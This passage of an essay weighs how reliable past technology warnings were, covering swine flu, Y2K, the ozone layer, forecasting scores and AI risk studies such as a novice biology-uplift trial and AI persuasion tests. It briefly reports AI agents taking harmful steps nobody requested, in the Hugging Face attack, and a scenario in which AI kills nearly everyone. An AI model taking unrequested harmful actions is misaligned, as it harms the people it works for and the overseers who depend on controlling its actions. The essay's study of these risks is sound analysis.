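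Landau-Taylor dates the first popular fear of that kind to the years after the First World War, when writers and politicians across the West began to say that the next war would destroy civilisation. The British statesman Stanley Baldwin told Parliament in 1932 that it would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. Bombers later burned London, Dresden and Tokyo, but civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, and that tanks, aircraft and other new weapons caused less than a tenth of the deaths. Baldwin foresaw the bombing of cities but greatly overestimated the damage it could do to Europe as a whole. Anyone who scores his warning has to decide which of those matters more. He was wrong that civilisation would end, but he was much closer to the truth than the doctors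 who wrote about railway madness.

After 1945, people came to fear nuclear war, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, global warming and, most recently, AI. The essay describes a common pattern. Intellectuals work out what would happen if some trend went to its extreme, a few of them vividly describe it happening soon, and activists and film-makers repeat the description without the caveats. The public loses interest in each apocalypse after twenty or thirty years, usually without anyone having refuted the argument. This agrees with Orben's account of how panics end, but it is one essayist's reading of history, and he offers no measurements of public fear to support that figure.

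A more serious flaw is that he lists pollution among the failed prophecies and says that "the normal operation of industry" solved the problem. Yet he also reports that most wealthy countries made industry install scrubbers, treat its waste and line its landfills during the 1970s. Governments did that because people had warned them, so at least some of the apocalypses on his list never came because people averted them.

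### The famine that did not come

Paul Ehrlich's forecast of famine is a much clearer failure. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments began. Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia and elsewhere killed millions in that decade, not hundreds of millions. The world's population has since grown from about 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion, and food is more abundant than when he wrote.

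New varieties of wheat and rice greatly increased harvests in Asia from the late 1960s, and without them many more people would probably have gone hungry. But this work began before Ehrlich's warning. Norman Borlaug had been breeding better wheat in Mexico since the 1940s, and India was already importing his seed before the book came out. More importantly, Ehrlich had said that it was too late to prevent the deaths, so his forecast was wrong. He could have claimed some credit for averting the harm if he had said that the deaths would come unless people acted.

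Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* is hard to fit into a simple rule about which warnings to trust. Ehrlich was a scientist, he gave a date, and he described a mechanism, in which a population that grows faster than its food supply eventually starves. But he studied butterflies, and the weak step in his argument was a claim about how fast farmers could raise their yields.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

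Famous failures like this one show that false alarms happen, but not how often. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tried to count them by searching the literature and interviewing experts for cases in which someone had accused regulators of acting on a false alarm. They found 88, mostly from a handful of books by people who thought that governments regulated too much. Hansen and Tickner went over the list again in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, and printed all 88 cases with a verdict on each.

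Their strict definition of a false alarm has two parts. First, the authorities must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. A decision to study the matter further doesn't count. Second, later evidence must give at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% to 95%, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Four cases met both conditions.

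| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

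The swine flu warning was the costliest of the four. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a flu virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Flu researchers had good reasons to worry. New strains often appeared in small numbers at the end of one season and spread widely the next. Major epidemics seemed to arrive every eleven years, so one was due in 1977, and another theory held that deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy years. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

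The swine flu virus did not return in the winter of 1976–77. About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The government later faced more than 4,100 lawsuits and paid $83 million in compensation. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, but the minutes show no real discussion of this.

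The other three did less damage. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, so the United States required a warning label in 1977. Scientists later concluded that it doesn't do so in people. In 1968, the American food regulator withdrew its approval of irradiated canned bacon after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young. It was also slow to approve other uses of irradiation. Later reviews found such food safe to eat. In 1971, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected Southern corn leaf blight, a plant disease, to ruin the harvest for a second year. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

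Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, thought that counting false alarms was an excellent idea but that the researchers had sorted the risks badly. His main charge is that they labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real" although nobody had demonstrated any harm. For instance, they took deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions for true values and treated disputed statistical associations as proven causes. By these criteria even a nonexistent risk can count as real, which could explain why they found so few false alarms.

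Hansen and colleagues responded in the same issue of the journal. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that sorting the cases is somewhat subjective and that other researchers might reach a different number. They say they have made their method transparent so that others can repeat it, and they stand by their finding that most of the cases alleged to be false alarms were not.

Some entries in the table support Cox. It lists monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally regard as safe, as a real risk. The table's definition of a false alarm also makes it much harder for a case to qualify as false than as unsettled, because proving that something does no harm is so difficult. The World Health Organization's cancer agency, which requires strong evidence before it calls a substance "probably not carcinogenic", had put only one substance in that category when the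 table was compiled. Under a standard like that, many false alarms will stay in the unsettled group for decades.

The rule about regulation causes a different problem. Health agencies kept recommending the MMR vaccine throughout the autism scare, so the paper classes the scare as an alarm without regulation. But large studies found no link with autism, and vaccination rates in Britain fell because parents believed there was one. In the ordinary sense, this was a harmful false alarm. The same group of eleven also includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that gave many women serious infections, so the whole group can't be reclassified as false alarms either.

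Four of the 88 cases, or 4.5%, were judged false alarms. Excluding the 32 unsettled cases raises the share to 7%. If every unsettled case and every unregulated alarm proved groundless, it would be 53%, and it could be higher still if Cox is right about some of the "real" risks. Even perfect sorting would not give the share of warnings that are false, because the researchers started from a list of complaints about warnings rather than a list of warnings. Their finding that such complaints are unreliable seems to hold despite the criticism. Acid rain, asbestos in schools and second-hand smoke were all on the list, and anyone who had taken it at face value would have dismissed some serious dangers.

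### Why both kinds of list mislead

Lists of ignored warnings have the opposite bias. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies on early warnings, all of which had been right and had not been acted on in time. The editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none that they thought suitable. In the case of asbestos, a British factory inspector reported on the harm from the dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last kinds of asbestos until 1999. Such cases can help readers understand how institutions ignore bad news, but they can't be used to estimate how often warnings are right.

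Humorists who collect failed warnings and campaigners who collect correct ones both choose their cases after they know the outcomes. Suppose people issued 1,000 warnings over a century and 100 were correct. A humorist could fill a book with 50 of the 900 wrong warnings, and a campaigner could fill another with 50 of the correct ones. Every story in both books could be true, but no reader of either would guess that 10% of the warnings were correct.

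Both books tend to leave out warnings that people heeded. A warning about a real danger that somebody then dealt with doesn't suit a humorist collecting false alarms or a campaigner collecting ignored warnings, and it makes a dull story because nothing happened. A fair sample would include every warning published in selected journals or newspapers over a set period, regardless of what happened afterwards.

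### Y2K and the ozone layer

Even with a fair sample, a warning is hard to score if people acted on it. The Y2K bug is the usual example. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so in January 2000 they would read "00" as 1900 and might calculate that a customer born in 1960 was minus sixty years old. Some people expected this to crash banks and power grids, bring down aircraft and launch missiles.

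Programmers worked on the Year 2000 bug for more than a decade. They rewrote dates with four-digit years, or changed the software to read low two-digit years as dates in the 2000s, and then tested whether linked systems worked together. American companies and government bodies alone spent about $100 billion. A United Nations centre tracked each country's progress and shared methods, and the United States and Russia cooperated so that a glitch in an early-warning system would not start a nuclear war. When 2000 arrived, very little went wrong, and many people decided the whole thing had been a panic.

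The Y2K errors that programmers missed show that the problem was real. Card readers in some British shops stopped working in the last days of 1999 because they checked dates a few days ahead. In Sheffield, a hospital computer got the ages of pregnant women wrong and gave more than 150 of them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The best evidence of overreaction to the Y2K bug comes from countries that did little. Italy, Russia and South Korea began repairs late or spent far less on them than the United States and Britain, yet they also had few serious failures. This may be partly because they depended less on computers. They also bought much of their software from companies that had already repaired it for American customers, and as late starters they could copy methods that others had paid to develop. But many small firms in rich countries did nothing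 in advance and came through well, fixing faults as they appeared, and low dependence on computers is a less convincing explanation there.

It seems best to treat Y2K as two warnings. People who said that banks, hospitals and payroll offices would make costly errors were right, and the repairs averted most of the harm. The prediction that planes would crash was probably a false alarm, and some of the repair money went on problems that could have been fixed after they caused a failure.

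The ozone layer, which shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer, is a clearer example of averted harm, because scientists could measure the danger as it grew and again after governments acted. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers put in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

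The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Two years later, research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found the least ozone where reactive chlorine was most plentiful. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, thirteen years after the first warning, and later tightened it from a reduction in CFCs to an almost complete ban.

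Chlorine in the atmosphere has been falling since the 1990s, and ozone over Antarctica has begun to recover. Scientists who assess the Montreal Protocol for the United Nations expect ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica and around 2040 over most of the world. In one simulation of a world without the treaty, two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. That result can't be tested directly, but chlorine and ozone did change as expected from the theory, both when emissions rose and when they fell, whereas no comparable measurement exists for Y2K.

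Ozone depletion is one of the 88 alleged false alarms because a 1994 book called it one, but Hansen and Tickner class it as a real risk. The Palladium essay lists the replacement of CFCs among the ways industry coped with problems that pessimists had thought fatal. Anyone who counts past warnings has to look deliberately for real risks that have been labelled false alarms.

### How far a warning should move an estimate

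People raise the alarm about harmless technologies as well as harmful ones, but some kinds of warning are much more common when the danger is real. Those are the warnings that should change an estimate of a technology's risk. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this works.

Suppose that 1,000 new technologies arrive, and that 20 of them (2%) will do serious, widespread harm unless somebody intervenes. People raise an alarm about 95% of the harmful technologies and 90% of the harmless ones. That makes 19 alarms about harmful technologies and 882 about harmless ones. If all you know about a technology is that people are alarmed by it, the chance that it is harmful is 19 in 901, or 2.1%, compared with 2% before you heard the alarm.

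Now suppose that experts in the relevant field support a specific account of how a technology would cause harm for 70% of the 20 harmful technologies (14) and 10% of the 980 harmless ones (98). A technology with such a warning then has a 14 in 112 chance of being harmful, or 12.5%.

The difference lies in the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a piece of evidence appears when a claim is true than when it is false. For mere alarm the ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06. For the expert-backed mechanism it is 70/10, or 7. To update an estimate, write it as odds and multiply by the ratio:

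odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying those odds by 7 gives 1 to 7, or one chance in eight, which is 12.5% again.

If people have panicked about nearly every new technology, their panic over the next one is evidence of neither danger nor safety. The absence of an expert-backed mechanism for harm can be more reassuring. In the example, 888 technologies have no such mechanism against them, and only 6 of those (0.7%) are harmful.

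The result depends heavily on how often experts support a mechanism that turns out to be wrong. If they supported one for 40% of harmless technologies instead of 10%, the chance of harm would rise only to 3.4%, not 12.5%. Nobody knows the true percentages, because finding them would take a fair sample, which neither the humorist nor the campaigner collects. A second piece of evidence with a ratio of 7 would raise the 12.5% to 50%, but only if it were independent of the first, and experts who all rely on the same study don't provide independent evidence.

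### Which warnings deserve attention

The cases suggest that one sign of a high ratio is a mechanism whose steps other people can check before the harm arrives. Molina and Rowland's argument had several such steps, and any of them could have failed. CFCs might have broken down near the ground, or chlorine might have been scarce in the stratosphere. The doctors who wrote about railway madness also had a mechanism of sorts, but they thought that many cases lay hidden until the patient became violent, so seeing calm passengers could not count as evidence against their claim.

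Expert support counts most when the experts know about the step in the argument that is most likely to be wrong. Ehrlich's warning depended on claims about farming, which was outside his expertise. The fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and swallow the Earth had even less support, since the physicists who understood the question rejected it. Agreement is also stronger evidence when experts reach it independently. The experts President Ford consulted on swine flu voted unanimously for mass vaccination, but they voted together, at a meeting that many of the scientists felt was a formality.

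A warning is weak evidence of danger if the person would have given it even if there were no danger. Edison had a reason to call his rival's product deadly whether or not it was, so his word alone should have persuaded people very little. A company's assurance that its own product is safe is weak evidence for the same reason. A manufacturer's admission of a fault in its own product is stronger evidence, because admitting a fault usually hurts the manufacturer, and it would be less likely to do so if the fault didn't exist. Feeks's death was evidence about New York's wires regardless of who stood to gain from it.

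A warning that becomes stronger when people test it deserves more attention than one that only sounds convincing at first. In 1976, experts had several plausible reasons to expect a swine flu pandemic. Then British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed even minor symptoms. A study on monkeys also pointed to a mild disease. Officials knew of the British result but went ahead with mass vaccination. The 1974 warning that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer rested on laboratory chemistry and calculation. Later measurements strengthened it, because ozone over Antarctica had fallen much more than anyone had predicted.

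## The record of warnings and reassurances about AI

At the DealBook Summit where Guo spoke about trains, the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies keep releasing new systems and the world hasn't ended. His charge concerns warnings about AI itself, so anyone can test it by comparing those warnings with what happened. The same test applies to predictions that AI would not get far or do much harm.

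Like the humorist's and the campaigner's books, famous predictions can't supply a base rate, but they can show what sort of mistakes people make about AI.

### How to score a prediction

A prediction needs a date and a test that both sides would apply in the same way. "By the end of 2021, a program will read chest X-rays more accurately than the average radiologist" more or less meets both requirements, while "AI will transform medicine" meets neither.

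If the forecaster also gives a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines it as the average of (*o* − *p*)², where *p* is the forecaster's probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, she can expect a score of

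*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²,

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that an AI system will cause a major blackout this year, and none occurs. Her Brier score is 0.0025, which is excellent. A rival who said 1% scores slightly better, but one year without such a blackout is very weak evidence that his forecast was more accurate. That outcome had a 95% chance if she was right and a 99% chance if he was, a likelihood ratio of 1.04.

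A forecaster who gives sixty independent warnings at 5% each should expect about three to come true. If her estimates are right, the chance that none does is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. If the true chance is 1% each time, that figure is 55%, so sixty failures favour a rival who said 1% by about 12 to 1. Her average Brier score would still be 0.0025, so a good score can hide a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. It helps to compare the expected number of hits with the actual number as well.

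Whether the warnings are independent matters a great deal. If all sixty assume that companies will soon let AI run power grids unattended, and companies don't, the warnings fail together. In the extreme case, where the warnings always succeed or fail together, the chance that all sixty fail is 95%, the same as for a single warning.

### Warnings that came due

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. If "completely obvious" means at least 95%, his five-year claim has a Brier score of 0.90 or worse. In 2025 the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the New York Times that year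 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

He is partly right about the direction of change. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who worked with AI found 29% more breast cancers and did 44% less image reading than those who worked without it. But reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, and a country that had followed his advice about the whole profession would now be short of doctors.

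OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs, is harder to score. In February 2019 the company said it would not release the full model because of concerns about malicious uses, such as fake news and spam. Journalists reported this as "too dangerous to release", but OpenAI called the decision an experiment and gave no probability of harm. It published larger versions in stages, released the full model in November, and reported no strong evidence of misuse. The delay was probably not the reason, since two students had built and published their own copy in August and no surge in fakes had followed. The warning therefore looks like a false alarm about GPT-2, but the uses OpenAI had listed did appear later, with better models. In 2024 the company reported that five covert influence operations had used its products, apparently without reaching much of an audience.

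Before the elections of 2024, many people feared that AI fakes would deceive voters on a large scale. The World Economic Forum's survey that January ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and its report said this could undermine the legitimacy of new governments. A claim that something "could" happen can't be scored, but a reader would reasonably have expected a large effect. That same month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. But Meta, which has an interest in the figure being low, reported that AI-made content was less than 1% of the election misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms. Kapoor and Narayanan, who had no such interest but were already sceptical, looked at 78 election deepfakes and found no intent to deceive in half of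 them. This evidence suggests that the warnings about 2024 were a false alarm. It is a weak guide to later elections, in which campaigns can use chatbots that argue with voters one at a time.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, is the easiest of the well-known warnings to check because it is full of dates and numbers. In February 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. The scenario has AI surpassing the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would take about 35 months, until early 2028.

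Forecasters' grades of their own predictions can be unreliable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions came true, but a programmer who checked a published list of them put the figure at 7%. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, concluded that progress had been slower than it forecast in its scenario, but its grades cover only the early steps. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and progress in 2025 is very weak evidence about whether a more capable system would do that.

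### Novices in a laboratory

AI companies and governments have also warned that chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public test of one part of that claim, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They did not teach the participants the techniques. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

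Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Subject experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, had expected 27% with LLMs and 12% without, but the large advantage they predicted didn't appear.

The trial had only nine successes in all, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. If LLMs had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that LLMs did not give beginners a huge benefit, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

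The participants' records suggest why strong test results didn't carry over. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source, perhaps because it is easier to learn what healthy cells look like from a video than from text. Trained biologists would have less trouble spotting wrong sequences and recognizing healthy cells, but the trial included none. It also used models from the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

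### Calls for caution

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The laboratories did not pause, no catastrophe followed, and critics now cite the letter as a false alarm.

The letter said that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. It didn't predict a catastrophe within six months, or by any date. People can ask for that kind of caution without thinking that disaster is likely. Suppose a pause would cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The pause is worthwhile if the disaster would do more than a hundred times as much harm as the pause, even though in 98 cases out of 100 there would have been no disaster without it.

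Calls for caution can also target models that don't pose the feared danger. In 2023 The Future Society, another non-profit, proposed outside audits, strict security and possible withdrawal for models trained with as few as 10^23 arithmetic operations. Meta had probably passed that level in a model it had already given away, and nothing terrible had come of it. Had governments adopted the rule, developers would have paid for unnecessary precautions. Anyone who asks for a pause should also be willing to say roughly how likely the harm is, so that others can judge whether the pause is worthwhile.

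Failed predictions of AI catastrophe are hard to find. The writer who had found no end-of-the-world predictions about trains asked on Twitter for specific, dated ones about AI and received none that qualified. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them sympathetic, so this is weak evidence that none exist. A better explanation for the shortage is that few people who warn of catastrophe give dates. In 2023 Hinton said that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, a prediction that can't be proved wrong until 2043. Yudkowsky now declines to give dates, but in 2001 his institute guessed that it would build an AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

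The writer who searched Twitter also proposed a deadline of about 2035. If no AI able to disempower humanity has appeared by then, it will be fair to accuse the people who warned of catastrophe of crying wolf. For now, that accusation is fair for some warnings about particular harms, such as mass deception in 2024, but the warnings of catastrophe have neither failed nor come true.

### Reassurances that came due

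Low forecasts of AI progress were also reassurances, intended or not. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament about long-term risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The two groups' Brier scores on that question are about 0.95 and 0.84, roughly as bad as Hinton's on radiologists. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that AI reached on three benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems), and the superforecasters were further off each time.

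Other forecasters had made the same mistake a year earlier. MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems, appeared in 2021, when the best models solved about 7% of them. Steinhardt, one of its designers, commissioned forecasts of what the best score would be in June 2022. The forecasters expected 12.7%, but a Google model scored 50.3%.

The paper that introduced MATH had suggested that the benchmark would stay hard. It calculated that, on the trends at the time, a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to solve 40% of the problems, far more than anyone could build. Google's model had 540 billion. But the calculation assumed that people would only make models bigger, and the paper said that progress would probably need new methods. Google trained its model on mathematical text, had it write out its working, and took the most common of many answers. The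 calculation may have been right, but anyone who took it to mean that MATH would stay hard was badly wrong.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based partly on talks with experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, says that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One possible explanation it offers is that AI capabilities rise together, so several years of misses may be a single mistake repeated, like the sixty warnings about power grids. Another is that the usual method, which starts from a base rate and adjusts it slightly, may work worse for AI than following a trend or a theory. That would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on the outside view. But the AI Futures Project followed trends and predicted faster progress than occurred, so abandoning base rates doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

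### Two predictions from the sceptics

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that would count against their view if they failed, though they gave no date for either. They argued that in some fields trained people already perform about as well as possible, because the remaining error is due to chance. They therefore predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the people work in teams with simple tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

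The best evidence on persuasion comes from researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions by text with either an AI or a person. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and could win £1,000. On a scale from 0 to 100, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. AI still out-persuaded the debaters after they had spent eight hours practising against it.

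The human debaters could match the AI's persuasiveness only when the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as a person's. Without those limits, the AI wrote about 294 words per message, compared with a debater's 54. The limits reduced its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Persuasion rose with the number of claims, and accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones.

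In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither AI nor fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

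These results cast doubt, at least for text, on Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that skilled people are near the limit of what persuasion can achieve. They don't refute the prediction based on it, because changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice and giving away part of £1 isn't clearly against one's interests. In 2025 the pair had already dismissed a test with a £20 bonus for this reason. They had also said it was unclear how much allowance to make for people's limited patience, and the AI's advantage did come from sheer volume, though a political campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down to human speed.

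Forecasting is closer to a direct test. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in the institute's ongoing contest. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets. That September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a field of hundreds. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth.

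Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters on ForecastBench last gave answers in 2024, mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute admits that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they can see. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found some support for this: none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench reliably beat the price it had been shown. The superforecasters didn't either, so the market questions may be a poor way to distinguish them from AI systems.

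Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not clearly beat trained teams at geopolitical forecasting therefore holds for now. AI has roughly matched individual superforecasters, on a mixture of questions that often had nothing to do with geopolitics. But the margin is shrinking. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says the best LLMs are now close to the best people, though it compares the tournament wins to exhibition matches. In 2025 he had written that they couldn't compete. Metaculus (2026), which runs the Cup, projected in February that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. If AI instead levels off near human accuracy, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right on a prediction that many people expected to fail. A fair test would pit AI against a team of superforecasters on new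 geopolitical questions, with no market prices to copy.

### Being right about capability

Forecasters mostly underestimated how well AI would do on well-defined tasks under test conditions, as with the Olympiad and MATH. Warnings that AI would soon change a profession, an election or a beginner's success in a laboratory were mostly premature. This is only a tendency, since *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred even on measured capability. Some warnings about behaviour have been more accurate, including the one that AI agents would take harmful steps nobody had asked for, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

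This is partly because tests leave out much of what makes real work hard. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One clue it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

People who foresaw rapid progress in AI have earned some trust about what it will be able to do next, but not the same trust about its dangers, because a capability is only one step towards a harm. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to help design a dangerous pathogen by 2030, a 10% chance that someone with the means then uses it, and a 20% chance that health authorities fail to contain the outbreak. The chance of disaster is 1%. If AI gains the ability, the 50% becomes 100% and the chance of disaster doubles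 to 2%. The forecaster was right about the capability, but nothing has confirmed the 10% or the 20%.

The same gap appears in the 2022 tournament. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The experts had been less wrong about AI benchmarks, but that is weak support for their higher figure. The Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and none of those questions tested whether people could contain or undo the harm done by a very capable system.

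## Reversibility: whether a mistake can be undone

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI, but some mistakes are easier to undo than others. If a council replaces a roundabout with traffic lights and the queues get longer, it can put the roundabout back, but it can't restore a four-hundred-year-old oak that it felled to make room for the lights. People who call AI exceptional often mean that mistakes with AI would be irreversible, like felling the oak.

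### What cannot be undone

A harm deserves special caution when it is serious and when undoing it is impossible, or would cost so much or take so long that there would be no point. Permanence alone is no cause for alarm, as Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. He notes that in one sense everything is irreversible, since a couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July elsewhere, and that the loss of a wisdom tooth is permanent too.

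Death can't be undone, but reversibility is more often a matter of how much a repair would cost and how good it would be. People can replant a felled forest, for example, but according to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, the new forest may look like the old one and still have a different ecology. Sunstein thinks that some things, such as a species of tiger, differ in kind from anything that could replace them, so valuing their loss in money leaves out part of why people mind it.

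A choice can also close off later choices, whether or not it harms anyone. A town that sells its last open field to a housebuilder may get a good price, but it can't build a hospital there ten years later. Economists usually mean this when they call an investment irreversible, because the firm can't get its money back.

Sometimes people can reverse a decision but not the harm it caused. If a new drug kills a patient, for example, the regulator can still withdraw the drug. But a company that publishes an AI model for anyone to download can't take it back, even if the model has harmed nobody.

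People can often judge whether a choice is reversible before they know what might go wrong. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* gives the examples of CFCs and PCBs, chemicals once common in electrical equipment. Enough was known from the start about how long both would last and how widely they would spread to predict that any harm they caused would take many years to go away. Persistence is a reason to look harder for harm, but it doesn't prove that there is any, since glass lasts a long time too.

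### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued that people can rarely control a technology in time, because it is easy to change only while it is new, before they know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that it is hard to change. In 1900 a city could have kept cars out of its centre without much trouble, but nobody had seen a city full of cars. By 1960 the smog was obvious, but people could reach thousands of homes and workplaces only by driving.

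The legal scholar Parson finds in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that later experience was less bleak than this. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. An engine may be novel, but chemists already understand the gases in its exhaust. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road and then made manufacturers clean them up. Accidents in nuclear power and aviation were hard to predict, but a fairly small number of trained organisations ran the systems and could build in several layers of protection.

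Parson warns that regulators can catch up in this way only if nature can tolerate the delay. A rule that arrives ten years late is no use if the damage is sudden or permanent. He also lists AI among the technologies that are hardest to control, because the term covers many different activities and a rule for "AI" as a whole can easily miss the danger. That is a good reason to assess reversibility separately for each way of releasing or using AI.

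### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out when it is better to delay an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher imagined officials deciding whether to open a redwood forest to loggers. If the officials preserve the forest this year, they can still allow logging next year, but they can't preserve it once it has been logged. The chance to learn more before deciding gives preservation an extra value, usually called option value.

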